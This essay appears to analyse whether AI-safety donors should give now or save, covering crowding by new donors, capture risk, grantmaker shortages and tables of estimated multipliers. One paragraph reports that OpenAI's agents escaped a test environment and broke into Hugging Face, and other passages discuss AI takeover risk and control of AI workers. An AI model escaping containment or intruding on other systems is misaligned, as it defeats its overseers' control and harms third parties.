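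Timelines have also shortened. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus then gave 2040 as the median date for AGI, with a 25% chance by 2030. The head of AI grantmaking at Coefficient Giving has since come to expect transformative AI sooner because of faster progress and AI companies' revenue growth. The 2030 row of the 2022 table is therefore closer to the largest funder's view than the 2040 row.

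In 2022, the field spent about $120 million, or 3% of the $4 billion available. It will spend about $1.85 billion in 2026, some fifteen times as much. But if $40 billion to $100 billion is now available, that is still only 2% to 5% of it (own calculation), so the share spent has, surprisingly, hardly changed.

The model's best schedule would spend a larger share now than in 2022, because there is more money and less time, but it would be a mistake to take that literally. Spending 20% of $40 billion would take $8 billion a year, more than four times the present total, and under the model's returns it would produce only about 55% more new research (own calculation). The model also assumes that a funder can spend any amount at once, and no funder can. Most of the $40 billion or more is still in shares that the holders can't sell.

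The price of influence has probably risen faster than Cook guessed. He suggested that investing in AI companies to influence them might cost on the order of $100 million a year. Anthropic's offering in November raised nearly $120 billion, so an investor with $100 million would now be barely noticeable.

### The wave of new donations

The simplest argument for spending early is Jeff Kaufman's example of a charity that expects $1 million from others this year and $10 million next year. An extra $100,000 would make up 9% of this year's budget or 1% of next year's. With η = 0.7, a dollar does about five times as much good this year as next year, so a donor would need to earn about 400% in a year to justify waiting (own calculation).

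If other people's spending grows by a factor of g while a donor waits, each saved dollar must grow by a factor of g^η to keep up. By one estimate, AI-safety giving has recently grown about 1.6-fold a year. With η at 0.7, a saver would need a yearly return of 39%. Coefficient Giving's commitments are growing nearly threefold this year, and at that pace the saver would need to double the money in a year (own derivation). Ordinary investments return far less than either figure, though shares in AI companies have sometimes come close.

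One objection is that the wave may not come. In late 2025, a commenter responding to Kaufman warned that people who become rich seldom stay as generous as they had planned, and others recalled that grantees had relied on FTX's money. Anthropic has since listed seven months before the median date in the prediction market Kaufman cited, but it is still uncertain how much of the money donors will give. The argument works even if the wave is unlikely. If it either arrives in full or fails completely, and savings earn 7%, waiting a year is better only if the chance of failure is above about 92% (own calculation).

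Another commenter asked why the largest funders hadn't already moved money from the rich years to the poor ones until it did equal good in each, which would remove the advantage of giving early for everyone else. Coefficient Giving is trying to do this, but says staff time is its main constraint. So giving early probably still has some advantage, though less than in the example.

Last spring, somebody who works on AI-safety communications and policy argued that the field needs "unhobbled" donors, who can give quickly, publicly and without worrying about their reputations. Part of the argument is that donors should give early. Large funders are good at making the second or third grant to an organization with a track record, so whoever makes the first grant helps decide what will later receive hundreds of millions. Students are choosing now between capabilities work, safety and policy. The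 first groups to frame an issue for politicians also get more attention for less money. The writer was confident about giving early but less confident about how much it matters, and offered no measurements.

Coefficient Giving's recent grants follow a similar logic on a larger scale. It approved $160 million, its largest AI-safety grant so far, for Resolution, a new organization led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. Resolution will do rigorous work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Coefficient Giving has also started Project Tailwind, a program to find founders, and it hopes the organizations it funds now will be able to use other people's money well in a few years. It thinks most of this work is worthwhile even if AGI takes a long time.

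There is one good example of an early grant proving useful quickly. According to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, Coefficient Giving made that grant to Redwood Research, an AI-safety nonprofit, in November 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in outside investigators, including Redwood's chief scientist. Redwood already had a staff and a reputation by then, and a grant made after the break-in could not have provided either in time.

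### Saving for a later date

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) is a rough research note that questions whether donors should concentrate on the possibility that AGI comes very soon. It compares how much good a given effort would do if AI that can do all of AI research by itself arrived at the end of 2027, in 2035 or in 2045.

Preventing an AI takeover is worth more the better the future would otherwise be. Two researchers each estimated how good that future would be by multiplying the chances they gave to avoiding extreme concentration of power, other catastrophes, bad values and failures of judgment. They estimated that it would be 29% and 54% better, respectively, if AI research became fully automated in 2035 rather than 2027. A 2027 arrival leaves little time to prevent a small group from seizing power. By 2045, China is more likely to lead, which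 both consider worse. On these estimates, it makes sense for a funder to concentrate on 2027 only if its money would reduce takeover risk by 29% to 54% more than with a 2035 arrival, or if it considers 2027 sufficiently more likely.

According to the note, researchers who can start today may well pass that test, but money probably doesn't. Tens of billions would be hard to spend well if AGI arrived next year, because there wouldn't be time to start projects and train people. The note advises funders to pay most attention to scenarios closer to 2035. It also acknowledges that estimates made on a different day could easily have reversed the ranking of 2027 and 2035.

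Aiming at 2035 still requires an early start on some work that pays off only in the long run, such as teaching students, supporting junior politicians and building a safety field in China. The case for saving depends on growth. The note suggests that the community's resources might keep growing at 10% to 25% a year, and says the risks of drift and lost money "can be priced into our growth rate". Over nine years, such growth multiplies resources by 2.4 to 7.5. A 2% hazard lowers this to 2.0 to 6.4 if captured money is merely lost, and to 1.7 to 5.6 if k = 1 (own calculation). The growth rate can therefore account for the risk if the funder subtracts h × (1 + k) from it, not just h.

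The shortage of grantmakers also leaves money unspent. By one count from inside the field, only 30 to 60 people in the world do serious evaluation of AI-safety grants. Coefficient Giving's technical team tripled its staff and went from $40 million of grants in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025, and a member of the team thought the good done per dollar had stayed about the same. If that self-assessment is right, the field was short of evaluators rather than good projects, and returns diminished very little over that range.

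A reader who has evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund replied that he could immediately name five organizations that could each use another $10 million. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker answered that some organizations want other funders, some have projects that fall just below Coefficient's standard, and some are still waiting in its queue. So a smaller donor can often give now even when the biggest funder can't. The shortage of evaluators justifies waiting only for money that nobody competent has time to direct, and hiring more evaluators would shorten that wait.

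The strongest reason to save is that AI systems may soon do safety research themselves. Once an AI system can do a job well, a funder can rent as many copies as it can afford, all equally skilled. Forethought expects this to be more useful if AI progress is slow enough that people can hire capable AI workers and still control them for a long time. It also expects cheap AI labor to create "crazy philanthropic bargains" for donors who adapt faster than big institutions.

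The researcher whose estimate I used above, who now mainly studies this question, thinks that funding all AI-safety nonprofits until superintelligence would cost only about $7 billion in today's money. That is a small part of what donors may have, so most of the rest might go to computing power for AI safety researchers. But the same researcher estimates that $1 billion saved for computing power would reduce the risk of takeover by 0.04 percentage points, or perhaps 0.1 with very good investing, while $1 billion given to nonprofits today would reduce it by 0.15 points.

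The advantage of spending now shrinks as nonprofits get more money and their returns fall. If doubling their budgets halves the value of an extra dollar, as the researcher roughly expects, spending now stays ahead until the field spends about $2.4 billion a year under the optimistic estimate for saving, or $6 billion under the other estimate (own calculation, starting from the researcher's $1.6 billion for 2026). On these numbers, donors as a group should give somewhat more than they do now and save the rest. The researcher calls the estimates for AI labor very unstable.

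The best AI researchers will probably be models from frontier developers, so buying AI labor also means paying those companies. Part of the price finances the next model, though this isn't capture because the donor still gets the safety work. If 40 cents of each dollar goes to frontier development, the purchase loses 4% of its value if k for that money is 0.1 and 40% if k is 1 (own illustration). A funder could reduce this loss by running freely downloadable models on rented computers, but those models would be weaker. In an intelligence explosion, the companies might also keep their computing power for themselves, leaving donors nothing to buy.

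Manifund's more basic objection is that if donors are handing hundreds of billions to AI systems to solve alignment, people have already given up control. It wants funders to spend while humans still hold power. The disagreement is partly about what the money is for. The writer of Manifund's reply says in a comment that MacAskill thinks futures in which humanity survives vary enormously in quality, so steering toward the best ones matters more to him than avoiding extinction. The best time to steer may come later.

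The two sides disagree less about what to do this year. MacAskill favors giving perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year to present opportunities, and thinks the best option will often be spending that lets donors give more, and give better, at the crucial time. Manifund answers that most good grants already do this.

### The work that company-linked donors may avoid

Kaufman's argument depends on the new donors funding the same things as the old ones. If they don't, money from other sources may be worth more later, which would give its holders a reason to save it.

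Some people suspect that donors with AI-company shares will mostly fund technical research that the companies also find useful, and avoid campaigns for a pause, binding regulation or close scrutiny of their employers. One skeptic expects the typical gift to pay for inoffensive safety research that is unlikely to prevent a catastrophe. Another writer compares the situation to drug companies funding the institute that tests their drugs, which makes the institute less able to say that a drug doesn't work, even if every researcher is honest. The same writer predicts that within five years, money from Anthropic shares will supply over 40% of AI-safety nonprofit funding, and that groups recommending binding limits will grow more slowly than the rest.

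We have little evidence either way, since the lock-up on most Anthropic shares hasn't ended. Staff at drug companies do give to critics of the industry, and Anthropic's employees don't all think alike. Anthropic has also said that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or pause frontier development, if others verifiably did the same. Its staff might therefore fund research on verifying such an agreement, even if they wouldn't fund protests outside their office.

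Some funding gaps don't depend on anyone's opinions. Most of the staff pledges can go only to charities, and American charities face limits on lobbying. Lobbying groups need donations that aren't tax-deductible, which few large donors want to give. A donor can give a federal candidate only about $7,000 directly, so a campaign needs many donors more than a single rich one. METR accepts no money from AI-company staff.

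For a small donor, the best timing may differ by type of work. Suppose others' spending on ordinary technical research grows tenfold in five years, while spending on work that company-linked donors avoid, such as advocacy and outside scrutiny, stays flat. With η = 0.7 and a 7% return, a dollar saved for five years is worth 0.28 in research and 1.40 in the avoided work, compared with 1 for a dollar spent today (own calculation). Under these assumptions, an independent donor would give to research now and save for advocacy and outside scrutiny.

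TNW points to another reason to hold independent money. The budget for scrutinizing AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth, so if their shares crash, funding for evaluators will fall, perhaps just when evaluators are most needed. If that funding halved, each remaining dollar would be about 1.6 times as valuable (own calculation, η = 0.7), which would help a donor whose reserve isn't in AI shares.

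The counterargument is that work of this kind takes years to become effective because credibility is slow to build. Suppose a new watchdog needs three years to become effective, and the chance that transformative AI arrives first is 10% by year three, 20% by year five and 40% by year eight. If a donor gives a dollar today, the watchdog is ready in time in 90% of cases, so the dollar is worth $0.90. A donor who waits five years has $1.40 to give, but the watchdog is ready in time in only 60% of cases, so the money is worth $0.84. In this example, waiting is better if the watchdog already works, because money given in year five is useful immediately. It arrives in time in 80% of cases, so the $1.40 is worth $1.12 (own illustration).

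The scarcity of independent money is a reason to save money to keep such groups alive, but a poor reason to delay founding them. A donor with $50 million could start several groups this year and promise to support them if richer donors stay away or the groups' funding collapses.

### How far each factor moves the decision

The table compares giving a dollar now with holding it for five years, for a small, independent donor. Each figure is the multiplier that one factor applies to the value of the saved dollar when nothing else changes, so 0.5 means the factor halves it. The factors are in order of the gap between their worst and best cases. All the ranges are judgments, and η is 0.7 throughout (own calculations).

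| Factor | Worst case for saving | Middle | Best case for saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investment return | 1.16 (3% a year) | 1.40 (7% a year) | 10 (the low end of Forethought's forecast) |
| Other donors' spending on the same work | 0.20 (grows tenfold) | 0.32 (grows fivefold) | 1 (no growth) |
| AI workers make later grants go further | 1 (no help) | 1.5 | 4 |
| Money arrives too late to matter | 0.50 (50% chance) | 0.80 (20%) | 0.95 (5%) |
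| Capture of the saved money | 0.55 (5% a year, k = 1) | 0.93 (1% a year, k = 0.5) | 0.99 (0.2% a year, k = 0) |
| Change in grantee drift, with k = 0.5 | 0.84 (15% later, 5% now) | 1 (no change) | 1.19 (5% later, 15% now) |
| Ordinary loss, through drift to other causes or expropriation | 0.77 (5% a year) | 0.90 (2% a year) | 0.98 (0.5% a year) |

Capture ranks fifth, only slightly behind the risk of being too late, but its rank depends heavily on k. With a hazard of 5% a year and k = 3, the saved dollar keeps only about a tenth of its value, and capture ranks first. Those values would fit hardly anyone except a holder who is likely to use the money to found a new AI company.

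Manifund's crowding point also links the first two rows. If AI shares grow tenfold, a dollar invested in them is worth 10 × 0.20, or about 2. If η were 1, the crowding would exactly cancel the growth.

Multiplying the factors gives the value of a saved dollar in three situations. In each, the dollar has a 20% chance of arriving too late, ordinary loss is 2% a year, and grantee drift stays the same.

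| Situation | Saved dollar, no capture | With capture at 1% a year, k = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary technical research: 7% return, others' spending grows fivefold, AI workers add 50% | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Work that company-linked donors avoid: 7% return, others' spending stays flat, no help from AI workers | 1.01 | 0.94 |
| A believer in Forethought's forecast: tenfold return, others' spending grows tenfold, AI workers add 50% | 2.2 | 2.0 |

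For ordinary technical research, the donor should give now even if the savings are perfectly safe from capture. A donor who expects a tenfold return should wait unless the hazard reaches about 6% a year with k = 1. Capture changes the decision only in the middle row, where the other considerations nearly balance and a hazard of 1% is enough to favor giving now, even if captured money does no harm. That row covers donors without AI shares who are deciding whether to save money for critics and watchdogs that the AI companies' own donors may not support.
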